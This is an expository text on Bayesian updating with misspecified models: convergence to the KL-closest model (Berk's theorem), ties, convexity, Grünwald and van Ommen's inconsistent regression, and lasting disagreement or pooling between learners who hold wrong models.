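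Another proposal would reserve the term "radical disagreement" for failures of absolute continuity, but these failures do not track distance in any ordinary sense. Someone who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance fails the condition relative to someone who gives it zero, whereas probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 do not violate it. The condition can also hold in one direction and fail in the other, as Gus and Ivy show.

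A more promising defence would require only that each rational person give some weight to every hypothesis that could be written as a computer program. There are countably many of these, so a learner can give them all positive weight. Solomonoff's universal prior does this, with a weight of roughly 2^(−K) for a hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits. Hutter stresses that if the truth is among the hypotheses, merging with it needs no further assumption about how the data arise.

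This requirement has drawbacks. No program can compute the universal prior exactly. For a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit program, the KL budget is about 693 nats, so forecasts can differ by more than 0.1 in up to about 35,000 periods. The requirement also makes Ivy irrational, because she gives no weight to "the coin is exactly fair", which has a very short program. Yet her even spread over all biases is a textbook way to express ignorance, and many statisticians would not consider it irrational.

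How much a failure of absolute continuity matters depends on what the agents want to agree about. If the coin is fair, Gus and Ivy will disagree forever about whether it is exactly fair, but their forecasts for the next toss will converge, and nobody betting on a few tosses could profit much from the difference. The lasting disagreement that Nielsen and Stewart's law permits may therefore have little practical effect, but the law also covers two people who are certain of biases of 2/3 and 1/3, whose forecasts for every toss stay a third apart.

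Nielsen and Stewart argue that anyone who takes Bayesian updating as the whole of rationality must give up the idea that sound method guarantees agreement, and that keeping this idea requires further rules about priors. The most popular candidate, a rule that beliefs should match known chances, usually fixes only a small part of a prior and leaves many ways for absolute continuity to fail.

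## One learner with a wrong model

Merging theorems describe what learners should expect under their own beliefs, and those expectations are wrong when none of a learner's models is true. Evidence still moves the learner's belief in a predictable direction. Economists are particularly interested in where it ends up because, as Esponda and Pouzo (2026) observe in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, people with incorrect beliefs about their environment appear throughout economics.

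### Why belief gathers on the closest model

Suppose each patient has a 10% chance of responding to a drug, independently of the others. Nora, a doctor, considers only three response rates, 1%, 20% and 40%, and gives each a probability of 1/3. She gives 10% no probability, so no evidence can convince her that it is the true rate.

In logarithms, the odds form of Bayes' rule for two models, q₁ and q₂, after n patients is

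log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [q₁(xᵢ)/q₂(xᵢ)]

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value under the true process, p*. Dividing both q₁ and q₂ by p* inside the logarithm shows what this value is:

expected value of log [q₁(x)/q₂(x)] = D(p*||q₂) − D(p*||q₁)

The log odds therefore drift towards the model with the smaller KL divergence from the truth, at a rate per observation equal to the difference between the two divergences, so the odds in favour of that model grow exponentially. The table shows Nora's posterior when exactly one patient in ten responds.

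| Model | Total variation from the truth | KL from the truth | After 10 patients | After 50 patients | After 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% respond | 0.09 | 0.144 | 22.8% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 20% respond | 0.10 | 0.037 | 67.1% | 99.5% | 99.998% |
| 40% respond | 0.30 | 0.226 | 10.1% | 0.008% | below 0.001% |

Nora becomes almost certain that the response rate is 20%, although 1% is slightly nearer to the truth in total variation. Each patient who responds multiplies the odds of 20% over 1% by 20, and each patient who does not respond divides them by only 1.24. One response and nine non-responses multiply the odds by 2.9.

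The prior affects only how long this takes. If Nora had started out thinking 1% was a thousand times as likely as 20%, it would take about 64 more patients for the 20% model to catch up. Luck matters more at first, and after 80 patients there is still an 18% chance that the 1% model is ahead because so few have responded.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general theorem of this kind. In Liang's version, for a finite set of models and independent data, the learner's total probability for the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth (the KL minimisers) goes to 1, with probability 1 under the true process. In Liang's example, a signal has probability 2/3 and the learner allows only 4/5 or 1/2. The divergences are 0.049 and 0.057, so belief goes to 4/5, but the difference is so small that it typically takes about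 580 signals to reach odds of 100 to 1.

The theorem requires at least one model with a finite divergence. If every model gave probability zero to something that can happen, the learner would eventually see data with probability zero under all of them, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

### Larger sets of models and dependent data

With infinitely many models, the law of large numbers for each one is no longer enough, because at every sample size some bad model may fit the data well by chance, even though each bad model fails eventually. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which belief still concentrates around the KL minimiser, and bounds how fast. The rate depends on how much prior probability lies close to the minimiser and on the entropy of the model set, which measures how many small regions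 are needed to cover it. One application is regression, where a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the right function for predicting one quantity from others, as least squares can.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, drops the assumption of independent data. He replaces the fixed divergence per observation with a rate h(θ) for each model θ, the rate at which the KL divergence of the true process from the model grows with the length of the sequence. If h_min is the lowest rate in the set, the posterior density at θ shrinks exponentially at rate h(θ) − h_min. The main assumptions are that each model's log-likelihood per observation converges, and that the prior gives very little weight to models for which it converges slowly. Shalizi compares the process to natural selection, with models as competing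 types and likelihood as fitness.

Shalizi's main example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. The learner's models are Markov chains with all probabilities positive, in which the next digit depends only on the last k digits, for any finite k. None of these models is correct, because in a block of more than k ones, the last k digits don't determine whether the number of ones so far is even. But chains with larger k can come as close to the truth as we like, so no chain is closest. The learner's belief moves to chains with ever larger k and eventually abandons each one. The predictions for the next digit still converge to the true probabilities, but the learner remains sure, wrongly, that a single one can appear between two zeros.

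### Ties

Under Berk's theorem, belief concentrates on a set of models, but the set may have several members, and belief need not settle on one of them. The simplest example is Dana, who allowed only the biases 1/4 and 3/4 for a fair coin. Both of her models have a KL divergence of 0.144 from the truth, so her log odds follow a random walk with no drift.

A learner in this position is usually very confident. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) discusses a similar learner whose two models give the coin biases of 0.2 and 0.8. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails differ by 100 or more with probability about one third. The learner's odds for one of these two equally bad models are then at least 4^100 to 1, or about 10^60 to 1. Ziheng Yang has conjectured that something similar explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing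 evolutionary trees are overconfident.

A near tie causes a milder version of the problem. If the coin's true bias is 0.6, the model with 0.8 is closer and the learner eventually settles on it, but after 50 tosses there is about a 6% chance that the learner favours 0.2. If the true bias were 0.8, so that one of the models was correct, that chance would be less than one in a million.

Parameters can also tie because they make identical predictions. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, describes a worker who wants to explain a poor career by her ability, q, and her circumstances, c, each between 0 and 1. She observes two results whose expected values are q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known number between 0 and 1. Both expected values are in fact zero, so either she must have no ability (q = 0), whatever her circumstances, or her ability and circumstances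 must both equal d.

Bayes' rule favours the explanation that she has no ability, for any smooth and positive prior. After t observations, the parameters that fit almost as well as the best ones lie within roughly 1/√t of them. They form a strip around the line q = 0, whose area shrinks like 1/√t, and a disc around the point (d, d), whose area shrinks like 1/t. The odds in favour of the line therefore grow like √t, apart from logarithmic factors. Jin calls the shrinkage exponent the local learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for the line and 1 for the point. Going from 100 observations to 10,000 makes the odds only about ten times larger, whereas Nora's odds grew exponentially.

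### Convex sets of models

A convex set of models has at most one KL minimiser, ignoring differences on outcomes that never happen. D(p*||q) is strictly convex in q, because −log q is, so if two models tied for closest to the truth p*, their average would be closer than either. In a convex set that average is also a model, so there can be no tie. If Dana allowed every bias from 3/5 to 3/4, her set of models would still be misspecified, but her belief would settle on 3/5.

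Finding the closest model to a given distribution is a projection, and the learner's projection varies the second argument of the KL divergence while keeping the truth in the first. The best-known theorem on KL projections varies the first argument instead. If r minimises D(q||p) over a convex set of distributions q, then every q in the set satisfies the Pythagorean inequality

D(q||p) ≥ D(q||r) + D(r||p)

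Swapping the arguments gives a statement that can be false for a convex set. Suppose an outcome is low, medium or high with true probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the models are all the mixtures of (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The closest model gives each outcome probability 1/3, and the KL divergence of the truth from it is 0.059. The divergence of this model from (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) is 0.096. These add up to 0.155, which is more than the 0.131 divergence of the truth from (1/6, 1/3, 1/2).

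For the learner's projection q̃ onto a convex set, the inequality that does hold is about ratios. For every model q in the set,

average of q(x)/q̃(x) under p* ≤ 1

To prove it, we move a small distance from q̃ towards q. The divergence from the truth changes at a rate of 1 minus this average, and the rate cannot be negative because q̃ is the minimiser.

Each observation x multiplies the odds of q against q̃ by q(x)/q̃(x). These odds never rise on average, just as if q̃ were true, so the chance that a rival's odds against q̃ ever reach 100 times their starting value is at most 1%. A doctor who allowed every response rate from 20% to 40% would have this protection even if the true rate were 10%. Here q̃ is the 20% rate, and each observation multiplies the odds of the 40% rate against it by 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.875 on average.

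Nora's three models do not form a convex set, and the likelihood ratio of the 1% model to the 20% model averages 1.12 per patient. The average odds for the 1% model over the 20% model therefore rise, even though the average log odds fall, because the odds become very large in rare runs. If none of the first 22 patients responds, which happens about 10% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of more than 100.

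*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) shows that, for a convex set of distributions, one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's conditions is equivalent to a simpler condition on KL divergence. Grünwald and van Ommen add that, in general, belief concentrates as fast as it would with a correct model only if the set is convex. This is a strong requirement, and even the normal distributions with variance 1 do not meet it, since a mixture of two of them can have two peaks.

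A set of models can have a single member closest to the truth without being convex. The normal distributions with variance 1 do not form a convex set, but for any true process with finite variance, the closest of them is the one with the same mean as the process, and the swapped Pythagorean statement holds with equality. These distributions belong to a large class of models called exponential families. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, shows that under mild conditions belief about such models converges to a single point even if they are wrong.

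### Predictions that beat every model

A learner predicts with a mixture of models, which may be closer to the truth than any one of them. After ten patients with one response, Nora expects the next patient to respond with probability 17.7%. The KL divergence of the truth from this prediction is 0.023, compared with 0.037 for her best model. Shalizi credits the general argument to Scott Page. If M is the mixture with weights wᵢ on the models qᵢ, then

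D(p*||M) = Σ wᵢ D(p*||qᵢ) − Σ wᵢ × (average of log [M(x)/qᵢ(x)] under p*)

The last sum is never negative, and it is larger when the models disagree more about the kind of data that actually occur. A group of bad models can therefore predict well together if they make different mistakes.

Nora soon loses this advantage. By the 50th patient she has put nearly all of her belief on 20%, so her prediction is also close to 20%. Dana loses more. Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, her total log score is on average about 1,395 below that of someone who knows the coin is fair. If she had ignored every toss and kept her weights at 1/2, her predictions would have been exactly right.

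Bayes' rule guarantees that the learner will not do much worse than the best model. On any sequence of data, whether or not any of the models is true, the learner's total log score falls below a model's by at most log(1/w), where w is the learner's prior weight on that model. The same quantity bounds the total disagreement between two people's forecasts. For Nora the shortfall is at most log 3, or about 1.1, however many patients she sees.

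The learner's lead over the KL minimiser is also limited, because the mixture never gives the data a higher probability than the model that fits best in hindsight. With a few models and a single minimiser, no other model stays ahead for long, so the mixture gains little. But with very many models, some will by chance fit the data much better than the minimiser, and the mixture can stay ahead for a long time.

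### A regression that does not settle

Grünwald and van Ommen show what a wrong model can do in linear regression, one of the most common statistical methods. Their learner predicts a number Y using a set of linear models, one for each number of variables from 0 to 50. Each model assumes normal errors with the same variance at every data point. The prior over models puts somewhat more weight on smaller ones, and the priors for the coefficients and the variance are standard.

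In both versions of the experiment, Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise. They differ in the noise:

| | Learner's assumptions correct | Learner's assumptions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Points where Y and all the variables are exactly zero | none | half, chosen by a fair coin |
| Noise variance at the other points | 1/40 | 1/20 |
| Average noise variance | 1/40 | 1/40 |
| Closest model in KL | four variables, coefficients 0.1, variance 1/40 | the same |

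In either case, the closest model has the true regression function, so no other model predicts Y with a smaller average squared error, and its variance equals that error. The points at zero lie exactly on its line, so one might expect them to help.

Standard Bayesian updating did very well when the learner's assumptions were correct, but when they were wrong, belief moved to models with more and more variables. Over the first 100 data points, the average squared error of the learner's predictions was about three times the best model's, and the learner was overconfident about their accuracy. These results are averages over 30 runs.

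With 50 variables, the learner eventually recovered. With 100, recovery took many more data points. Under correct assumptions, the extra variables made hardly any difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many variables the learner would never recover, though the experiment does not prove it. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that a learner can fail to ever recover in a more artificial classification problem.

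The learner can predict poorly in squared error and still meet the guarantee about log scores because it predicts with a mixture of models. In this experiment, the guarantee is that the learner's total expected log score falls short of the best model's by at most about 3 log n after n points, plus a constant. For any single linear model, a log score close to the best implies a squared error close to the best, but this need not hold for a mixture. Good log scores and bad squared errors can occur together only if the mixture differs substantially from every model in the set, which means that belief has not concentrated.

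Each single model has the same variance everywhere, although the true noise is zero at half of the points, so no single model can match how the noise varies. The mixture's variance can change from point to point. A model with many variables can fit the noisy points closely and so have a small error variance. Uncertainty about its coefficients adds variance where the variables are far from zero, but none at the noiseless points, where they are all zero. The mixture is therefore very precise at the noiseless points and less precise at the noisy ones, as the data are.

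A simplified calculation shows how a learner's log score can improve while its squared error doubles. Suppose the learner's predictive distribution is normal. At the easy points it has the right mean and a variance of 0.001, compared with 0.025 for the best model. At the other points its variance is also 0.025, but a poor regression function raises the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.10. The learner's log score is then better by log 5, or 1.61, at each easy point and worse by 1 on average at each of the others. The average gain is about 0.30 per point.

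In one run, the learner was more than 30 ahead of the best model in total log score by about the 90th point. Under the learner's own beliefs, the probability of beating the true model by K or more is at most e^(−K), so a lead this large had a probability of less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because log scores correspond to how much one can compress data. A learner can use it to detect that the models are wrong without knowing the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does.

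They chose the data to cause trouble, and anyone who plotted the data would notice that half of the points are at zero. The problem is smaller but still present if these points are only close to zero. They acknowledge that it is unknown how often anything similar happens in real data.

With a finite number of variables, belief eventually reaches the KL minimiser, so the experiment is consistent with Berk's theorem. But a theorem about the limit can be little help to someone with 100 data points. The conditions that guarantee concentration are also stricter for a wrong model than for a correct one, and they fail here when the number of variables is infinite.

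### Whether the KL minimiser is a good place to end up

The KL minimiser is by definition the model with the best expected log score, so it is the right choice for compressing data or for maximising expected log wealth when betting against fixed odds. It may be a poor choice for other purposes. Suppose the drug is worth giving only if more than 15% of patients respond. Nora ends up certain that 20% do, and gives it to everyone. She would have made the right decision if she had settled on 1%, a model that the evidence led her to abandon.

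Grünwald and van Ommen suggest asking which tasks are served well by minimising KL divergence for a given set of models. For linear models with a constant error variance, these include predicting with a small squared error and estimating the size of that error. A learner who cares only about such tasks has a reason to want the KL minimiser even when the models are wrong, but must still find it. For other tasks, more data will not help, and the learner needs different models or a different way of scoring them. A Bayesian normally forms one posterior and uses it for every decision, which makes sense only for someone who trusts the models in every respect.

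People often use Bayesian methods successfully with models they know to be false, so Grünwald and van Ommen reject two views of Bayesian inference with wrong models. Strict Bayesians might say that a person whose models all leave out the truth has misstated their beliefs and should state better ones. Strict frequentists might say that nobody should expect Bayesian methods to work with wrong models. Grünwald and van Ommen challenge strict Bayesians to explain the success of these methods, since priors over such models cannot be anyone's real beliefs. The log-score guarantee gives strict Bayesians part of an answer because it holds whatever the truth is, but it covers only log scores.

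Even someone who cares only about prediction may do better by departing from Bayes' rule. Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify a way non-Bayesian updating can help a single learner in Berk's setting. Earlier work had found such advantages mainly in games, where updating differently changes what other people do. A lone learner could gain as Dana would have, by ignoring every toss and so predicting perfectly.

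## Two learners with wrong models

If none of a learner's models is true, the learner's beliefs drift towards the model closest to the truth in KL divergence. When two such learners see the same data, how far apart their beliefs end up depends mainly on whether their models are wrong in the same way.

### The same wrong models, different priors

A coin is fair, but Dana and Max both assume its bias is either 1/4 or 3/4. Dana gives each bias a prior probability of 1/2, while Max gives 3/4 a prior probability of 1/10. Both see the same tosses, so Dana's odds for 3/4 are always nine times Max's. The range of the log-ratio between their posteriors therefore stays at log 9, which limits the total variation distance between the posteriors to 1/2.

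| Heads minus tails | Dana's probability for 3/4 | Max's probability for 3/4 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 0.00002 |
| −2 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.99998 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 |

For a fair coin, the surplus of heads over tails is a random walk, which with probability 1 visits every integer infinitely often. The total variation therefore infinitely often reaches its maximum of 1/2 and infinitely often falls below any given positive number. Most of the time it is close to zero, because the surplus after n tosses is typically about √n in size. At the 10,000th toss, the total variation has only about a 5% chance of exceeding 0.01. The two learners nearly always agree, but the value they are both almost certain of is sometimes 1/4 and sometimes 3/4.

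The Blackwell-Dubins theorem implies that Dana and Max are each certain their beliefs will merge. They are wrong because both give probability zero to the actual long-run frequency, 1/2.

If the coin's bias were 0.6, there would be no tie, and by Berk's theorem both learners would settle on 3/4. The total variation between their posteriors would go to zero even though both were wrong, so agreement between people who share a set of models is poor evidence for those models.

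### The same readings, different assumptions

Now suppose two laboratories use one thermometer to measure a temperature θ. Each reading is θ plus a constant bias plus normal noise with standard deviation s. The first laboratory is certain that the bias is zero, and the second is certain that it is d. Both start with nearly flat priors. After n readings, the first laboratory's posterior is centred on the average reading and the second's lies d below it. Both have standard deviation s/√n. For two normal distributions with equal variance, KL divergence is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance, so

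D = n × d²/(2s²)

in either direction. With d = 0.2s:

| Readings | Gap between estimates | Standard deviation of each posterior | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2s | 0.32s | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.2s | 0.10s | 2 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.2s | 0.03s | 20 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 0.2s | 0.01s | 200 | above 0.999 |

At least one laboratory is wrong about the thermometer, but it is impossible to tell which from the readings. Each laboratory's models include the correct distribution of readings, but the two laboratories pair that distribution with different temperatures, so they make the same predictions for the next reading.

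If s is half a degree, the estimates differ by a tenth of a degree throughout, which for most purposes counts as agreement. The KL divergence grows because both laboratories become more certain while the gap between their estimates stays the same. When the KL divergence is 20, each laboratory expects to lead the other by 20 in log score once the exact temperature is known, but few decisions depend on knowing the temperature that exactly.

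The difference in means has the opposite fault, because it doesn't reflect how certain each laboratory is. Suppose a hospital must discard a vaccine if its temperature was above a limit halfway between the two estimates. After 10 readings, each laboratory is 62% sure that the temperature was on its own side of the limit, and after 1,000 readings each is 99.9% sure. The gap between the estimates is the same in both cases, but the laboratories are almost certain of opposite decisions only after 1,000 readings.

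The KL divergence no longer grows without limit if each laboratory treats its assumed bias as a best guess with standard deviation τ. Each laboratory's posterior standard deviation for θ then never falls below τ, and the divergence never exceeds d²/(2τ²). If τ equals d, the divergence is at most 0.5 and total variation stays below 0.39, however many readings arrive.

### A source whose bias is in dispute

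Suen studies this kind of doubt for news reports. Each report equals an unknown state of the world plus the source's unknown bias plus noise, and a viewer starts with a joint normal distribution over the state and the bias. With enough reports, the viewer learns the sum of the two but never their separate values. The viewer's estimate of the state approaches

initial estimate + φ × (true sum − sum the viewer expected)

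where φ is the prior covariance between the state and the sum, divided by the prior variance of the sum.

For example, two viewers both expect the state to be 0, but one expects a bias of 0 and the other a bias of 2. Each has a standard deviation of 1 for both the state and the bias, with no correlation between the two, so φ is 1/2. If the reports average 2, the first viewer's estimate of the state rises to 1. The second viewer's estimate stays at 0 because that viewer expected an average of 2. The KL divergence between their beliefs about the state rises from 0 to 1 and stops there, because each viewer's variance never falls below 1/2.

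φ can also be negative. Suppose a third viewer has a standard deviation of 1 for the state and 2 for the bias, and a correlation of −0.75 between them, perhaps from thinking that the source flatters governments most when they do badly. For this viewer φ is −1/4. If the reports are more favourable than expected by 2, the viewer's estimate of the state falls by 0.5. Suen calls such people defiant learners. Two people who start with the same estimates but different covariances end up with estimates on opposite sides of the starting point exactly when one of them is a defiant learner and the other is not.

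When people agree about the bias but not about the state, infinitely many reports multiply the variance of their estimates by (1 − φ)². The variance falls to a quarter of its initial value if φ = 1/2 and rises by 56% if φ = −1/4. None of these people is misspecified, since none of them rules out the true state or the true bias.

### Nearly certain of learning the truth

Suen's viewers can foresee that they will remain uncertain. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that disagreement can also last between people who are almost sure they will learn the truth.

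In their main example, the state is A or B, and each of many public signals points to one of the two. Suppose the first person is 99% sure that signals are right between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time, and the second is 99% sure that they are right between 71.5% and 72.5% of the time. Each person spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all frequencies. The first gives A a prior probability of 1/3, and the second gives it 2/3.

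If 70% of the signals point to A in the long run, the first person becomes almost certain of A. The second considers that frequency very unlikely, but equally so under A and B, and so returns to a prior of 2/3. If 72% point to A, the second person becomes certain of A and the first returns to a prior of 1/3. Whatever the long-run frequency, their probabilities for A end up at least about 1/3 apart. Before seeing any signals, each is about 99% sure that they will learn the state and nearly as sure that the other will not.

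The two learners' forecasts of future signals still merge, as the Blackwell-Dubins theorem requires, because both learn the long-run frequency. They disagree only about how to interpret that frequency.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which people know the signal probabilities exactly, there are arbitrarily small departures of this kind that make disagreement last. Whether a departure is small depends on the measure. The two people's preferred ranges lie only two percentage points apart, so the Wasserstein distance between their beliefs about the signals' accuracy is small. The total variation distance is 0.99, however, so their opinions about the signals were never similar as measured by an f-divergence.

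Smoother beliefs about accuracy can lead to less lasting disagreement. Suppose each person's belief is bell-shaped around a central guess, and both bells narrow towards certainty. The lasting disagreement vanishes if the tails fall off exponentially, as those of a normal distribution do, but survives if they fall off like a power. With equal priors, central guesses of 0.6 and 0.8, and tails that fall like the inverse square, each person expects to end up 0.2 away from the other. With guesses of 0.70 and 0.72, the gap is about 0.002.

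Lasting disagreement can also take a long time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty is small enough, the two people's beliefs come close together and stay close for any chosen length of time before they separate. In the example with 70% of signals pointing to A, both people are more than 99.9% sure of A after 1,000 signals. The second person's belief in A returns to about 2/3 only after some 20,000 signals, when there are enough data to tell 70% from 72%. Someone who studied the two after only a few hundred signals would see them agree.

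### Opposite certainties from the same reports

People whose models are wrong in different ways can become confident of opposite conclusions. Olga and Pete read the same newspapers and wonder whether a minister is competent. Olga thinks the press is hostile, and expects 60% of reports to be favourable if the minister is competent and 30% if not. Pete thinks the press is friendly, and expects 80% and 50%. In fact, 55% of reports are favourable.

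| | KL of the truth from Olga's model | KL of the truth from Pete's model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.005 | 0.159 | 0.082 |
| Not competent | 0.135 | 0.005 | 0.070 |

Olga and Pete differ only in how many favourable reports they would expect from an incompetent minister. Every favourable report raises both their probabilities of competence, and every unfavourable one lowers both. Over many reports, each moves towards the closer of their own two models, which is competence for Olga and incompetence for Pete. If they start at even odds and 22 of the first 40 reports are favourable, Olga gives competence 99.4% and Pete gives it 0.2%. The KL divergence of Olga's belief from Pete's then grows by about 0.15 per report.

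Bohren and Hauser (2021) give a general criterion for such outcomes in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*. In their main setting, people arrive one after another, and most learn about a state with two possible values from a private signal and the choices of earlier people. Each type of person may have a different wrong model of the signals or of the other people. Bohren and Hauser assume that everyone agrees on which state each signal or choice favours, but people may disagree about how strongly.

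This problem is harder than Olga and Pete's because what people see depends on what others already believe. Bohren and Hauser show that it is enough to examine the cases in which every type is certain of one state or the other. In each case, they compute the KL divergence of the actual choices from those each type would expect under each state. If every type is certain of the state with the smaller divergence for that type, beliefs that come near this case can stay there. If no case passes this test, the types' beliefs never all settle. Two types can end up certain of different states only if that case passes and some sequence of choices can drive their beliefs apart, which may be impossible if the types are similar and start with the same prior.

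In one of their examples, some people slant every signal towards one state, while others read signals correctly but do not know that anyone slants them. The outcome is the same for both groups. If 80% of people read signals correctly, everyone learns the truth however strong the slant is. If only half do, a strong enough slant stops everyone from learning it.

### Opinions held one question at a time

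Two people who use the same wrong shortcut can also become certain of opposite answers. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2019) studies people who hold a separate probability for each question and ignore any dependence between the answers.

Suppose two economists want to know whether the economy is strong and whether a stimulus works. Each quarter, the economy and the stimulus each produce a success with probability 0.8 if the answer to that question is yes and 0.2 if it is no. The economists see only the number of successes. Exactly one answer is in fact yes, so in 68% of quarters there is one success, which could have come from either the economy or the stimulus. The first economist gives a strong economy probability 0.6 and a working stimulus 0.5, while the second gives them 0.5 and 0.6.

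If both were full Bayesians, they would learn that exactly one answer is yes. The first would give 60% to the economy being the strong factor, and the second 40%. The total variation between their beliefs would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and stay there. If they instead keep only separate probabilities, each ends up certain of the answer they initially favoured, and the total variation goes to 1.

After one ambiguous quarter, the first economist's probability for the stimulus falls to 0.46, as it would for a full Bayesian. But a full Bayesian would also remember that the two answers are now negatively related. The first economist forgets this and treats 0.6 and 0.46 as independent opinions when interpreting the next ambiguous quarter, and so repeatedly counts the initial leaning as evidence.

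Loh and Phelan also give a KL condition under which a wrong set of answers attracts beliefs. It must be closer to the truth than any set that changes just one of its answers, and closer than any mixture of the sets that change the same answer. Suppose the stimulus produces successes with probability 0.7 or 0.3 instead of 0.8 or 0.2, and the truth is a strong economy and a useless stimulus. The KL divergence of the truth from the opposite pair is 0.054, compared with 0.219 from two yes answers and 0.442 from two no answers. Someone who starts close enough to the opposite pair will therefore probably stay there, although the data would eventually lead a full Bayesian to the truth. When both answers really are yes, or both no, even a learner who keeps separate probabilities converges to the truth from any starting point.

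### Learning from what other people do

In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) study people who share a mistaken view of others. Each person receives one private signal about an unknown state, then sees only the choices of people they meet at random. Those choices depend on tastes as well as beliefs.

Suppose a product's quality lies between −1 and 1, and a person buys it if they expect its quality plus their taste to be above zero. Tastes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but everyone thinks the standard deviation is 0.99. The total variation distance between the true and supposed distributions is only about 0.005. If everyone became sure of some quality, the share of people who buy would match the share they expected only if that quality were zero. At any other value, they would keep seeing more or fewer purchases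 than expected and would change their minds. Everyone therefore becomes certain that the quality is zero, whatever it really is.

This happens because people put less and less weight on their private signals, so their purchases come to depend on quality only through their beliefs about it. Frick and colleagues prove that for any true distribution of tastes and any state, some arbitrarily small misperception makes everyone certain of that state. Everyone makes the same error, so two people in this population would not disagree.

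By contrast, Bohren and Hauser prove that everyone in their setting learns the truth if people's models are close enough to correct. This is because some people always act on their own signals alone, so the choices that others see always give new information about the state. Frick and colleagues find that with finitely many states, people still learn the truth despite any misperception below some threshold, but the threshold shrinks to zero as the number of states grows.

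Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, finds a similar fragility when people see a selected record of earlier choices, as on a website that displays purchases more often than decisions not to buy. People who know the selection rule can correct for it, for instance by giving less weight to choices the site displays more often. But arbitrarily small errors about the rule can destroy learning, because people may read a missing record as proof of a particular choice.

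A wrong view of others can also help. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) considers people who choose in turn between two options after seeing all earlier choices and a private signal. Very strong signals are possible but rare, and an exponent α measures how rare. People may believe that everyone else's signals have a different exponent.

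| Exponent people assume for others, minus the true one | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (they overrate others' signals) | Everyone may end up copying the wrong choice for ever |
| Between 0 and 1 (they mildly underrate them) | The expected number of wrong choices is finite |
| 1 or more (they greatly underrate them) | People keep making both choices for ever |

With a correct model, the expected number of wrong choices is finite only if α is below 1. People who mildly underrate others rely more on their own signals, so later people learn more from their choices. Each of them does slightly worse than they could, but the group does better.

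### Averaging beliefs in a network

Olga and Pete became certain of opposite conclusions without talking to each other. Suppose instead that before each new report, each of them moves a quarter of the way towards the other's log odds, and then updates by their own model. This is a geometric pool with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Pooling halves the gap between their log odds, and the next report adds 0.22 to the gap if it is favourable and 0.36 if it is not. If they start from the same prior, their log odds can therefore never differ by more than 0.36/(1 − 1/2), or about 0.71, and their probabilities by more than 0.18, whatever the reports are. After 40 reports, with 22 favourable, Olga would give competence a probability of about 45% and Pete about 32%.

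Pooling does not affect the average of the two readers' log odds. Each report changes it by the average of the readers' own updates, so it drifts towards the hypothesis with the smaller average KL divergence, which is incompetence in the table (0.070 against 0.082). The difference is small, so the average takes about 380 reports to reach odds of 100 to 1.

If one reader listens more than the other, the average must give more weight to the more influential reader. When Olga's share of the influence is above 54%, both readers end up certain that the minister is competent. The same data can therefore lead to either conclusion, depending on how much each reader listens to the other.

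Angelia Nedić, Alex Olshevsky and César Uribe analysed rules of this kind for larger networks, in which each person may have different data and different models. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, the group settles on the hypothesis with the smallest sum of KL divergences, weighted by each person's influence, even if that hypothesis is false. A group can therefore identify a hypothesis that no member could identify alone. But it learns only at its members' average rate, whereas one Bayesian with everyone's independent data would learn at the sum of their rates.

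Averaging affects the two laboratories even more. If they pool in the same way before each reading, the gap between their estimates after 1,000 readings is about 0.0004s instead of 0.2s, and the KL divergence is about 0.00008 instead of 20. They come to agree on the temperature implied by a bias of d/2, which neither believed in at the start and which may also be wrong.

Ali Jadbabaie, Pooya Molavi, Alvaro Sandroni and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi studied a linear version in 2012. Each person updates on a private signal by Bayes' rule, then takes an ordinary weighted average of the updated belief and the neighbours' beliefs. According to Bohren and Hauser's summary, people who give enough weight to their own signals almost surely learn the truth. Linear averaging also limits separation. If two people each put a weight of 3/4 on their own belief and 1/4 on the other's, averaging halves the total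 variation distance between their beliefs.

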